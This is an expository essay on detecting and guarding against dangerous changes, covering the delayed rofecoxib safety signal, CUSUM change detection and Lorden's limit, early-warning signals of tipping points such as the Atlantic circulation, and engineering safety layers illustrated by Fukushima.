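Jüni and colleagues also pooled the randomised trials of rofecoxib, adding each one in the year its safety data first became available. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients. The risk was 2.30 times as high with rofecoxib as with the alternatives (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

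Merck's chief executive disagreed, telling a US Senate committee in November 2004 that the combined trials had shown no difference between rofecoxib and placebo until APPROVe (Medical Xpress, 2009). The pooled figures partly support this. When Jüni and colleagues looked only at comparisons with placebo, the risk was 1.04 times as high with rofecoxib. But the confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 3.12, so those trials couldn't rule out a tripling of the risk.

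In 2009 Joseph Ross and colleagues argued that placebo trials would have exposed the danger of rofecoxib by 2001 if Merck had disclosed them all. Six of the 30 trials they analysed had come to light only through lawsuits. By June 2001 the pooled data showed a 35% increase in deaths and cardiovascular events, on the edge of statistical significance. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* quotes Merck's reply that the analysis "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions", and notes that every member of the team had worked as a consultant for people suing Merck. Those ties are a reason for caution, but Jüni and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion five years earlier, relying more on the comparison with naproxen.

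*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs what analysts would have seen in health records covering 30 million Europeans. In the third quarter of 2000, they would have seen heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib at 4.5 times the normal rate. That figure was probably too high, because the ratio later settled at around 2 and the method didn't correct for other differences between users and non-users. Delays in obtaining the data could also have postponed detection by six months to a year.

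In VigiBase, by contrast, the signal passed the usual level only in the last quarter of 2004, after rofecoxib was withdrawn. About 93% of the heart attacks in those reports had happened while the drug was on sale, but people reported them only after the publicity. The signal was strongest in 2008, more than three years after sales ended. Patadia and colleagues may exaggerate how late the reports were, since the diagnostic terms they list for VigiBase don't include plain "myocardial infarction". FDA staff had already written two reviews of possible heart problems in February 2001.

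In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) tried two methods on British records. They first compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who hadn't, and found a clear signal after three years. They then compared each patient's prescriptions just before the event with that patient's earlier prescriptions, and found a clear signal after two years. The second method exaggerates the risk when a drug is becoming more popular, as new drugs usually are, so its earlier date is less reliable.

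| Evidence or action | Date | Months after approval |
|---|---|---|
| FDA receives VIGOR results | June 2000 | 13 |
| Signal in European health records (Patadia and colleagues) | July–September 2000 | 14–16 |
| Clear excess in pooled trials (Jüni and colleagues) | End of 2000 | 19 |
| First signal in British records (Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | May 2001 | 24 |
| Warning on the label | April 2002 | 35 |
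| Withdrawal | September 2004 | 64 |
| Signal in VigiBase (Patadia and colleagues) | October–December 2004 | 65–67 |

In the reconstructions, the researchers already knew which drug and which illness to examine. A real monitoring system would not know this, so it would have to check many combinations. With 1,000 drugs and 100 illnesses, there are 100,000 pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would produce about 5,000 false signals even if every drug were harmless.

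By the end of 2000, the evidence was strong enough to justify an alarm. Naproxen would have needed an implausibly large protective effect to explain the results, and millions of people were taking rofecoxib for a condition that other drugs could treat. On this view, the detection delay was about 19 months and the response time about 45. Better statistics could have shortened the detection delay slightly, but most of the lost time came after the evidence existed, while Merck and the FDA accepted the reassuring explanation that naproxen was protective and nobody kept a public running total of the trial results.

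Meanwhile the number of people at risk grew. In the European records, patients took rofecoxib for a combined 5,562 years in all of 2000, and for 8,959 years in just the first quarter of 2004. Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the drug may have caused 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. They applied the excess in APPROVe, 16 events per 1,000 patients, to all 80 million users. This estimate is probably much too high, because patients in the trial took the drug for more than two years on average and many ordinary users took it briefly.

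### How to detect a change in a trend

Regulators could compare people who took rofecoxib with people who didn't. An economy, a climate or a field of research often has no comparison group, so analysts have to compare recent data with the past.

Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and then starts to rise by 30. Analysts read it every two months, so the average rise between readings goes from 2.5 points to 5. These rises have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Even under the old trend, about one reading in six would show a rise of 5 points or more, so a single such reading is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

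CUSUM, the running-total method that the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up this weak evidence. For the index, it works as follows:

1. Find how far the index has risen since the last reading.
2. Calculate a score of 0.4 × (rise − 3.75). The score is positive if the rise fits the new trend better than the old one, and negative if it fits worse.
3. Add the score to the running total. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
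4. Raise the alarm if the total has reached a level chosen in advance.

The 3.75 is halfway between the two averages, and the 0.4 is the difference between them divided by the variance (2.5 ÷ 2.5²). These made-up readings show the method at work, with the trend changing after the third:

| Reading | Rise | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.9 | 0 |
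| 4 | 6.0 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3.5 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 7.0 | +1.3 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 4.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 5.5 | +0.7 | 3.1 |

With the alarm level at 2.5, the alarm comes at the eighth reading, ten months after the change. Step 3 resets the total because nobody knows when the change will happen. Without the reset, years of ordinary readings before the change would drive the total far below zero, and it would have to climb back before it could raise an alarm.

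### The shortest possible delay

After the change, the total rises by an average of 0.5 per reading. Statisticians call this average the information per reading. It equals half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations, and the shift here is one. Raising the alarm level increases the average delay proportionally but the time between false alarms exponentially (*Sequential change-point detection*, 2022).

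The mathematician Gary Lorden found the limit that applies to every method of this kind. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, judged each method by its average delay in the worst case, given a minimum average time between false alarms. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(mean number of readings between false alarms) ÷ information per reading

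No method can come closer to this limit than CUSUM. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) cites a later proof that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard at any false-alarm rate. More sophisticated statistics therefore can't remove the delay if the assumptions hold.

If analysts accept one false alarm in 20 years, or 120 readings, the delay is the natural logarithm of 120 (about 4.8) divided by 0.5, which is 9.6 readings, or about 19 months. If they accept one in 2 years, or 12 readings, the delay is about 10 months.

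Detection takes fewer readings when each one carries more information. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's formula to language models that begin to make false statements partway through a text. Each word or word fragment supplies about 3.5 units of information, seven times as much as a reading of the index, so an ideal detector would need only one or two. A model also produces many words a second, whereas the index is read only six times a year.

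### What can make the delay longer or shorter

Lorden's formula is an approximation for large samples. With only 5 or 10 readings here, it gives the right pattern but overstates the delay. A refinement by the statistician David Siegmund gives an average delay for the index of about 13 months with one false alarm in 20 years, and about 5 months with one in 2 years. All these figures are averages, so some alarms would come much later.

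Both calculations assume that the errors in successive readings are independent, but often they aren't. If one unusually high rise tends to follow another, a run of them is weaker evidence of a new trend. If the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.5 and halves with each further reading, the information per reading falls to a third, and Lorden's formula gives a delay of 57 months instead of 19. Analysts who overlooked the correlation and kept the old alarm level would get far more false alarms than they planned for.

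Correlation between errors can also help. If analysts measure the index too high on one date, the rise up to that date will look too large and the next rise too small, so the two errors tend to cancel. A method that allows for this can detect a change sooner than one that treats the errors as independent.

More frequent readings may not help. If the variation comes from the process itself, each monthly reading contains half as much information as a reading taken every two months, so analysts learn no more per year. A second index with independent errors would be more useful. If the same change affected both indexes and the second was just as informative, adding it would double the information and roughly halve the delay.

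The example also assumes that analysts know both trends. In practice they have to estimate the old one. With two years of readings, the standard error of that estimate would be about 4 points a year, which is large compared with the 15-point change they want to find. They also have to guess the new trend. If the index accelerated only to 22.5 points a year, the average score would be zero and the running total would reach the alarm level only through random variation. With the level set for one false alarm in 20 years, the alarm would take almost three years on average.

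### What a false alarm is worth

Under Lorden's formula, each tenfold reduction in false alarms lengthens the delay by the same amount, about 9 months for the index. The dangerous process continues during the delay. If the index keeps rising by 30 points a year, a 13-month delay leaves it about 16 points above the old trend. If the index tracks something that grows exponentially, the delay does much more harm.

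| Average time between false alarms | Delay by Lorden's formula | Refined delay | Growth by the alarm, if doubling every 12 months | Growth by the alarm, if doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 months | 5 months | 1.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 20 years | 19 months | 13 months | 2.1 times | 9 times |
| 200 years | 28 months | 22 months | 3.5 times | about 40 times |

The growth columns use the refined delays and exclude the time needed to respond. If effective action took another 8 months, a quantity that doubles every 4 months would quadruple in that time. At a false-alarm rate of one in 20 years, it would be about 36 times its original size by the time the action took effect.

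The right alarm level therefore depends on what people do when the alarm sounds. If the only possible response is to shut everything down, they will want strong evidence and have to accept a long delay. A less drastic first step can justify a much lower level. Analysts could use the same running total with two levels, one that prompts an investigation and a higher one that stops the process. For the index, investigators would have about 8 months on average between the lower level and the higher one. In 2000, the FDA could have treated the VIGOR results on rofecoxib as grounds for demanding a placebo trial of heart risk, without first deciding whether to ban the drug.

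Even with that approach, an alarm level that produces one false alarm every 2 years will produce about ten in 20 years if nothing changes. Investigators who have found nothing several times may be slow to respond when the trend does change.

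## Can a dangerous transition be seen coming?

CUSUM and similar methods raise an alarm only after a process has changed. Some systems start to behave differently as a change approaches, and ecologists and climate scientists have tried to use this as an early warning. If it works, the alarm comes before the change begins, which leaves more time to respond.

### How a system slows down before it tips

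The state of a system, such as the number of fish in a lake, can be pictured as a ball at the bottom of a valley, with a ridge on one side and a deeper valley beyond it. Weather and other disturbances give the ball small random pushes. In a steep valley it soon returns to the bottom. A slow change in conditions, such as heavier fishing, flattens the valley and lowers the ridge. The ball then takes longer to return, which scientists call critical slowing down, and it wanders further because the next push arrives before it has recovered from the last. Eventually the valley disappears and the ball rolls into the deeper one, where it stays even if conditions improve a little.

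Mathematicians call the disappearance of the valley a fold bifurcation. Close to a fold, very different systems follow almost the same equation. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, give it as

dx/dt = r − x²

Here x is the state of the system and r is how far conditions are from the tipping point. The system rests at x = √r, the bottom of the valley, and the top of the ridge is at x = −√r. A small displacement from the bottom shrinks at a rate of 2√r, the recovery rate. As r falls to zero, the bottom of the valley and the top of the ridge meet, and the recovery rate falls to zero.

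Researchers usually have to infer the recovery rate from regular readings. If the rate is k and the readings are a time t apart, a fraction ρ = e^(−kt) of any displacement remains at the next reading. This fraction is also the correlation between successive readings, so it rises towards 1 as recovery slows. Each displacement is ρ times the previous one plus some new noise. In a steady state the variance V must therefore satisfy V = ρ²V + noise variance, which gives

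variance = noise variance ÷ (1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1.33 times the noise variance (1 ÷ 0.75). At 0.9, it is 5.26 times the noise variance (1 ÷ 0.19). A rise in correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 roughly quadruples the variance.

Slower recovery and rising variance appear late because the recovery rate falls with the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point. When conditions have moved three quarters of the way there, the recovery rate has only halved. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) uses a similar model in which the variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate, so the variance would only have doubled by that point. Measuring the variance also takes a long record. By the paper's formula, the standard error is 20% of the variance when the record is 50 times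 as long as the system's recovery time. That is about four years for a system that recovers in a month, and 50 years for one that recovers in a year.

### The Peter Lake experiment

Laboratory experiments support the theory. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes experiments in which yeast and cyanobacteria recovered more slowly as researchers pushed them towards collapse. The best-known test on a whole ecosystem took place in Peter Lake, a 2.7-hectare lake in northern Michigan. An earthen dike separates it from Paul Lake, but the two were once a single lake.

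Peter Lake contained mostly small fish that eat water fleas, which eat algae. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes an attempt to make largemouth bass, which eat the small fish, dominant in the lake. It had 39 adult bass at the start. The researchers added 12 in July 2008 and 30 in the summer of 2009, and the bass had produced about 1,300 young by late August 2009. Paul Lake, where bass already dominated, served as the control, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*. Floating sensors in both lakes measured chlorophyll, an indicator of the amount of algae, every five minutes.

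In July 2009 the recovery rate of chlorophyll in Peter Lake fell almost to zero and the correlation between daily readings approached 1. The variance was high for most of that year. Small fish declined to Paul Lake's level only around mid-August 2010, so the signals came roughly 13 months before the transition was complete. Paul Lake had the same weather, so weather is unlikely to have caused the difference.

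The 13 months run to the end of the transition. By July 2009 the team had been adding bass for a year, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the signals appeared "while a transition was underway". Their experiment could not show whether anyone could still have reversed the transition. They also chose nearly ideal conditions, in which the fish population changed slowly compared with the algae and the sensors took readings very often.

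In a later experiment, described in *Time scale of resilience loss*, researchers fertilised Peter Lake in 2015 to cause an algal bloom. Michael Pace and colleagues reported in 2017 that they stopped fertilising when the warning signals passed levels chosen in advance, and the algae then declined. Another lake, which they kept fertilising, had a large bloom. This is good evidence that a warning can be early enough to be useful, at least when the people watching the lake also control the cause and can stop it within a day.

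### How often the signals are wrong

Most places have no control lake, so analysts have to decide from a single record whether a rise in variance means a transition is coming. Boettiger and Hastings measured how often such decisions would be wrong. They used records of a simulated population, water fleas in a laboratory tank and the approach of an ice age as recorded in Antarctic ice. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold, and generated 500 artificial records from each model. They then tested how well two methods could tell the two sets apart. One method looks for a rising trend in variance, and the other calculates which model makes the record more probable.

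| Record | Readings | Approaching collapses detected, with 5% false alarms: variance | Same: model comparison | False alarms, if 90% of collapses are detected: variance | Same: model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice age | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the ice age, the trend in variance was about as informative as a random guess. Comparing models worked better in most cases, but it had an advantage because the artificial records came from the same two models being compared. Real systems will fit neither model exactly, so the method's perfect score for the ice age is probably too optimistic.

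Studying only systems that collapsed also makes the signals look more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations that die out if they fall below a critical size. Conditions stayed constant, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 populations collapsed by chance. Variance and correlation were more likely to rise in the readings before these collapses than in the populations overall. To fall to the critical size by chance, a population has to take many steps in the same direction, which raises both measures. Someone who searched historical records for collapses and checked the readings before them would therefore find "warnings" even where no tipping point had been approaching.

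According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, theory gives stronger reasons to expect critical slowing down in shallow lakes than in the other ecosystems it covers, so lakes should be a favourable case for early warnings. But *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested the signals on plankton records from lakes around the world and found that most of the signals did no better than chance. It also found few transitions of the type the theory describes. Routine lake monitoring rarely has the dense readings or the control that the Peter Lake team had.

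Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared collapsing honey bee hives with surviving ones, using 2018 records from ten hives in northern Italy. Five hives had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, while beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. Sensors recorded the temperature in each hive every 20 minutes. The team scored each signal by the chance that a randomly chosen collapsing hive would show a stronger trend in that signal than a randomly chosen survivor, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

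Variance scored 0.53 and correlation 0.38, or 0.32 and 0.48 with daily averages. The best signal was a fall in average temperature, which scored 0.66. With only five hives in each group, chance typically moves such a score up or down by about 0.19. The study therefore can't establish that average temperature is useful or rule out a modest value for the other signals.

The team used simulations to explain why a signal would be hard to find in a hive. They found no lasting, statistically significant signal in a year of simulated readings, however often they sampled. In a much longer record, the signals became significant after about 1,600 days, but mites and the virus they carry can destroy a colony within one or two years. Temperature is also an indirect measure of a colony's health. In several hives it stayed steady for weeks while the number of bees fell.

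### Transitions that give no warning

Some transitions would give no warning even in perfect data. A large enough disturbance can push a system out of a stable state while that state is still resilient. A fishing fleet that suddenly took most of the fish in a lake would have this effect, and earlier fish counts would show no sign of it. Several small random disturbances in the same direction can do the same.

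Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give a formula for the average wait until chance pushes the system over the ridge, which holds when the noise is weak:

average wait ≈ 2π × recovery time × e^(2 × ridge height ÷ noise strength)

The ridge height is proportional to r to the power of 1.5. If the exponent in the formula for the average wait starts at 8, the wait is about 19,000 recovery times. When r has fallen to 63% of its starting value, the ridge is half as high, the exponent is 4, and the wait is only about 430 of the original recovery times. Scientists can't predict which push will cause a transition, but the risk of a chance transition grows rapidly as conditions worsen, well before the tipping point.

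A system can collapse by chance before it reaches the tipping point, which limits how long a warning remains useful. In the Ditlevsens' simulations of a slow approach, 50 years of data were enough to detect the rise in variance reliably only from about 60 years before the tipping point. By about 20 years before it, the average wait for a chance collapse was already less than 50 years.

A system can also tip because conditions change too fast for it to follow. Suppose the valley keeps its shape but moves sideways, away from the ball. In the equation above, the pull towards the bottom is never stronger than r, so if the valley moves faster than r, the ball falls further behind until the ridge passes beneath it. The recovery rate measured before the valley began to move would be normal.

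Fast change also shortens the warning before an ordinary tipping point. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, heated a wire mesh inside a metre-long tube of flowing air. When they raised the power slowly, the air began to oscillate violently at about 600 watts. They then raised the voltage at different speeds. Correlation rose well before the oscillations began, but faster heating shortened the warning time. Variance hardly rose until the oscillations began.

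When the voltage rose by 120 millivolts a second, the tube stayed quiet until the power was about 470 watts past the tipping point. An operator who relied on the absence of noise would have thought the tube was still safe after it had passed that point.

Some gradual changes also produce different warning signs, or none. Boettiger and colleagues describe a predator-prey model in which variance falls before the prey die out, and a model food chain in which the top predator disappears with no change in variance. In another model, variance and correlation rise as grazing increases, but the population declines smoothly without reaching a tipping point. A rise in variance therefore means little unless researchers know what kind of transition to expect.

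### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of ocean currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. If meltwater and rain make the North Atlantic less salty, its surface water becomes lighter and sinks less readily, which could weaken the circulation and eventually make it collapse. Scientists have monitored the circulation continuously only since 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures to estimate its strength from 1870 to 2020. They took the temperature of a region south of Greenland and subtracted twice the global average to allow for global warming.

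Both variance and correlation in this record have been above their natural range since about 1970. The Ditlevsens assumed that conditions had been moving towards a fold at a constant speed since 1924, and calculated when those conditions would reach it. Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* reported their original range for the collapse, 2025 to 2095. They disclosed two coding errors in an updated archive of their code, *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024), and the journal published an *Author Correction* (2025). The paper now gives 2065 as the best estimate, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109.

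That range depends on their model and their measure of the circulation being right. When they subtracted the global average once, as earlier researchers had done, instead of twice, the estimate moved to 2123, with a range of 2075 to 2288. They prefer subtracting it twice because the result best matches a separate estimate of the circulation for 1957 to 2004. Because 2123 lies outside their main 95% range, that range understates the uncertainty.

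The date also depends on a long extrapolation. In their model, conditions had moved about two thirds of the way to the tipping point by 2020, when the variance would be only about 1.8 times its original level. A modest error in the early temperature records, when ships took few readings, could change that ratio noticeably. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues argued in 2024 that the data and assumptions are too uncertain for anyone to predict a date this way.

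Researchers can test the signals on collapses simulated in climate models. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found that in one model the signals gave up to 250 years of warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) simulated a collapse in a more recent model and found that the statistical methods gave results that depended on the years analysed. It proposed monitoring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, because this amount reached a minimum before the simulated collapse. Records that combine observations with models suggest that the real circulation is also moving towards collapse.

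van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, suggest a more visible sign. In their simulation, the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites have recorded a gradual northward shift since 1993, but no such jump. These physical signs are easier to interpret than a rise in variance, because scientists can check each step of the mechanism. But they still come from simulations.

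The latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), from 2021, is less alarming than the Ditlevsens' forecast. The IPCC concluded with medium confidence that the circulation would weaken during this century but not collapse abruptly before 2100. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (2026) reports that none of the climate models behind the assessment showed an abrupt collapse by 2100, but that the IPCC had lowered its confidence from high to medium. The paper adds that recent research has found both signs of destabilisation and mechanisms that could keep the circulation going.

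The models may also be too stable, as the Ditlevsens argue, and the IPCC's conclusion only covers the period up to 2100. Drijfhout and Rahmstorf (2025) describe simulations in which the northern part of the circulation was on course to shut down after that date. The evidence supports serious concern about the circulation, but not planning around a particular year.

### When a warning can justify a decision

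People can act on an early warning with some confidence when they know the mechanism. At Peter Lake, the team knew from earlier experiments and a model of the lake which changes to expect and where to look for them. Without that knowledge, they could not have told whether rising variance meant an approaching transition, a smooth decline or a run of unusual weather.

Conditions also have to change slowly compared with how fast the system recovers from disturbances. If a useful estimate of variance takes 50 recovery times, conditions must stay nearly constant for that long, and the system must take several times longer than that to reach the transition. Algae that recover within days can meet this requirement if the fish population affecting them changes over years. A bee colony that collapses in a single season probably can't.

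A reliable warning also needs plenty of data. Where more frequent readings would add little, measuring many places at once can help. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (Bandara, Yu and Masuda, 2026) simulated networks of connected parts, such as interacting species. Ordinary differences between the parts often hid the approach of a tipping point. Comparing each part with its own earlier state made the variance across the network a much more consistent warning, even with up to 80% of the parts unobserved. This comparison requires readings from a time when the network was far from tipping.

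Finally, people need to know how likely a warning is to be false. Suppose officials monitor 1,000 systems, of which 50 are approaching a tipping point. At the detection and false-alarm rates that Boettiger and Hastings found for variance in the simulated population, the officials would get alarms for about 12 of those 50 and about 48 of the 950 stable systems. Four out of five alarms would be false, so few officials would close a fishery because of one.

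For lakes or hives, researchers can estimate these rates by monitoring many of them, including those that don't collapse. There is only one Atlantic circulation, so for that they have to rely on simulations. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen suggest testing their method on climate models in which conditions worsen at different speeds. The test should also include simulations in which the circulation survives, and the analysts should not be told which ones those are.

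## How can a system be kept safe when no warning comes?

Chemical engineers group safety measures by how they work. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, distinguishes four kinds. Inherent measures remove a hazard or shrink it until it can do little damage. Passive measures, such as strong vessels, control a hazard without sensors or moving parts. Active measures, such as sprinklers, detect a dangerous condition and respond to it. Procedural measures depend on people following instructions. Hendershot ranks them in roughly that order, from most to least reliable.

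The order matters even more for a hazard that nobody recognises in time. Active measures fail if their sensors miss the danger, and so do procedures that begin with an alarm. Inherent and passive measures work whether or not anyone notices the hazard or responds quickly.

### Removing the hazard

In 1977 Trevor Kletz, of the British chemical company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He argued that companies should remove hazards where they can instead of relying on equipment and procedures to control them, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012). In 1974, a leak at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, had caused an explosion that killed 28 people. Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* that plants of this type held large amounts of hot, flammable liquid because each pass through the reactor converted only a little of it,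 and the rest had to go through again. A more efficient reaction would need less liquid and smaller, cheaper equipment. The gas that killed thousands of people at Bhopal, India, in 1984 was a chemical that companies stored because it was convenient, though they didn't need to store it.

Designers can use less of a dangerous material, replace it, keep it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant so that people make fewer mistakes. Hendershot describes a European company that had stored many tons of phosgene, a toxic gas. The company built a new process that made phosgene only when needed and fed it straight into the next stage.

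A substitute removes only the hazards its designers have in mind, and it can introduce others that people recognise only later. Early refrigerators used toxic chemicals such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. In the 1930s manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to avoid poisoning and fires, and only in the 1970s did scientists realise that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer.

Using less of a material is a better defence against unknown hazards, because a small amount usually does less harm of any kind. Some home refrigerators now use as little as 120 grams of isobutane, which is flammable. The total across all units also has to stay small. Each old refrigerator held only a little CFC, but manufacturers sold millions of them.

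Sometimes the hazard is what makes a process useful, as with the fuel in a nuclear reactor. Even where removing the hazard is practical, companies may be slow to do it. Kletz describes a compact rotating device that could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment. Very few were in use, partly because project managers didn't want to risk delays for a small saving in a project's total cost.

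### Barriers that need no alarm

When designers can't remove a hazard, they can sometimes contain it. Hendershot gives the example of a chemical reaction that could run out of control and reach a pressure of 120 pounds per square inch. A vessel that can withstand 200 will contain the reaction even if nobody notices that it has started to run away. The designers don't need to know when this will happen, but they do need to know the highest pressure the reaction could reach, which they can often calculate from the ingredients. A process that feeds on its surroundings, such as an epidemic, may have no useful upper bound.

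Passive barriers also need maintenance. Kletz points out that fire insulation can fall off, or workers can remove it for repairs and forget to put it back.

A reactor's layout can also provide passive protection. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, usually about 6% of full power at first. Kletz reports that in some newer designs, water circulates without a pump because hot water rises and cold water sinks, and this circulation can remove heat equal to 25% of full power. At Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where part of a reactor core melted in 1979, the layout of the pipes prevented this circulation.

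### How much do extra layers help?

Since any barrier can fail, engineers use several. If each of three layers fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million demands (0.01³). But one cause, such as a fire or a faulty batch of parts, can disable several layers at once. A common model assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures have a cause that disables every layer. If p is the chance that a layer fails when needed, then for three layers

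chance that all fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³

If each of three redundant components has a 0.01 probability of failing (p), and 10% of those failures (β) have a shared cause that disables all three, the probability that the whole system fails is 0.001 + 0.009³, or about one in 1,000. That is about a thousand times the one in a million calculated by assuming that the components fail independently.

| Layers | No shared causes | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
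|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

When 10% of failures are shared between layers, a third layer adds little safety and a fourth adds almost none. Cutting the shared fraction to 1% makes a three-layer system about ten times safer. Designers reduce shared failures by giving the layers separate power supplies, locations and maintenance crews, and operating principles that don't fail for the same reasons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has found that when it assesses a fault at a nuclear plant, much of the risk often comes from a greater potential for shared failures.

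It is hard to measure in advance what fraction of failures come from causes that the layers share. Engineers can test each layer separately, but those tests measure only how often each layer fails on its own. By the rule of three, they would need three million successful tests of the whole system to show that it fails less than once in a million demands. In practice, engineers who claim a rate of one in a million rely on an argument that no important shared cause exists, and they can rule out only the causes people have thought of.

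### The flood at Fukushima

A tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 emergency diesel generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. If each generator had a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least 12 would have been about 1 in 10²³.

In a 2015 report, the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes how this happened. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically and the generators started, as designed. About 40 minutes later the first wave arrived. It was 4 to 5 metres high, and the seawalls, which could protect the plant against a tsunami of up to 5.5 metres, stopped it. Ten minutes later a second wave reached 14 to 15 metres.

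The water destroyed the seawater pumps that cooled most of the generators. Three generators were cooled by air, but two of them had electrical equipment in a basement that flooded. Only the air-cooled generator at Unit 6, in a separate building on higher ground, kept running. Flooding also disabled the batteries at three reactors, so the operators of Units 1 and 2 couldn't read the water level or pressure inside them. The fuel melted in Units 1, 2 and 3. The surviving generator helped operators bring Units 5 and 6 to a safe shutdown nine days later.

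Unit 1 also had a mostly passive cooling system that needed no pump. Steam from the reactor condensed in tubes that ran through a tank of cold water, and the condensed water flowed back by gravity. Just before the tsunami, operators had followed their procedures and closed some of the system's valves to keep the reactor from cooling too fast. The valves needed electricity, so after the power failed, the operators couldn't get the system working again.

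Nuclear engineers call their system of layers defence in depth. The IAEA concluded that the flood struck the first three levels at once, namely the equipment for normal operation, for correcting faults and for controlling accidents. The measures at the fourth level, for limiting a severe accident, weren't available either.

The flood was partly foreseen. The plant's designers had assumed a maximum tsunami height of 3.1 metres, based on one from Chile in 1960. In 2009 the plant's owner, TEPCO, raised the estimate to 6.1 metres and moved some pump motors higher. Between 2007 and 2009 it also made a trial calculation using a different model of offshore earthquakes, and got about 15 metres. TEPCO asked a society of civil engineers to review the method and took no extra precautions while it waited. Moving the electrical equipment out of the basement would have helped against any severe flood,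 whichever calculation was right.

### Are accidents inevitable in complex systems?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. His main example was Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Another instrument made the system appear to hold too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The individual faults were minor, and the operators couldn't see how they combined.

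Perrow attributed some accidents to two properties of systems, complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts can affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't readily see. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little chance to intervene. Adding safety devices can make a system more complex. Perrow also thought the two properties required incompatible kinds of management, since operators need freedom to deal with unexpected interactions but have to follow strict central rules when there is no time to think. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. He concluded that societies should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

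Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. They observed US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. On the carriers, crews followed rank during routine work, but when flying became intense they deferred to whoever knew most about the problem. This suggests that an organisation can combine management by rank with management by expertise. Karl Weick and colleagues later recounted that a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until someone found the tool, and commended the seaman the next day.

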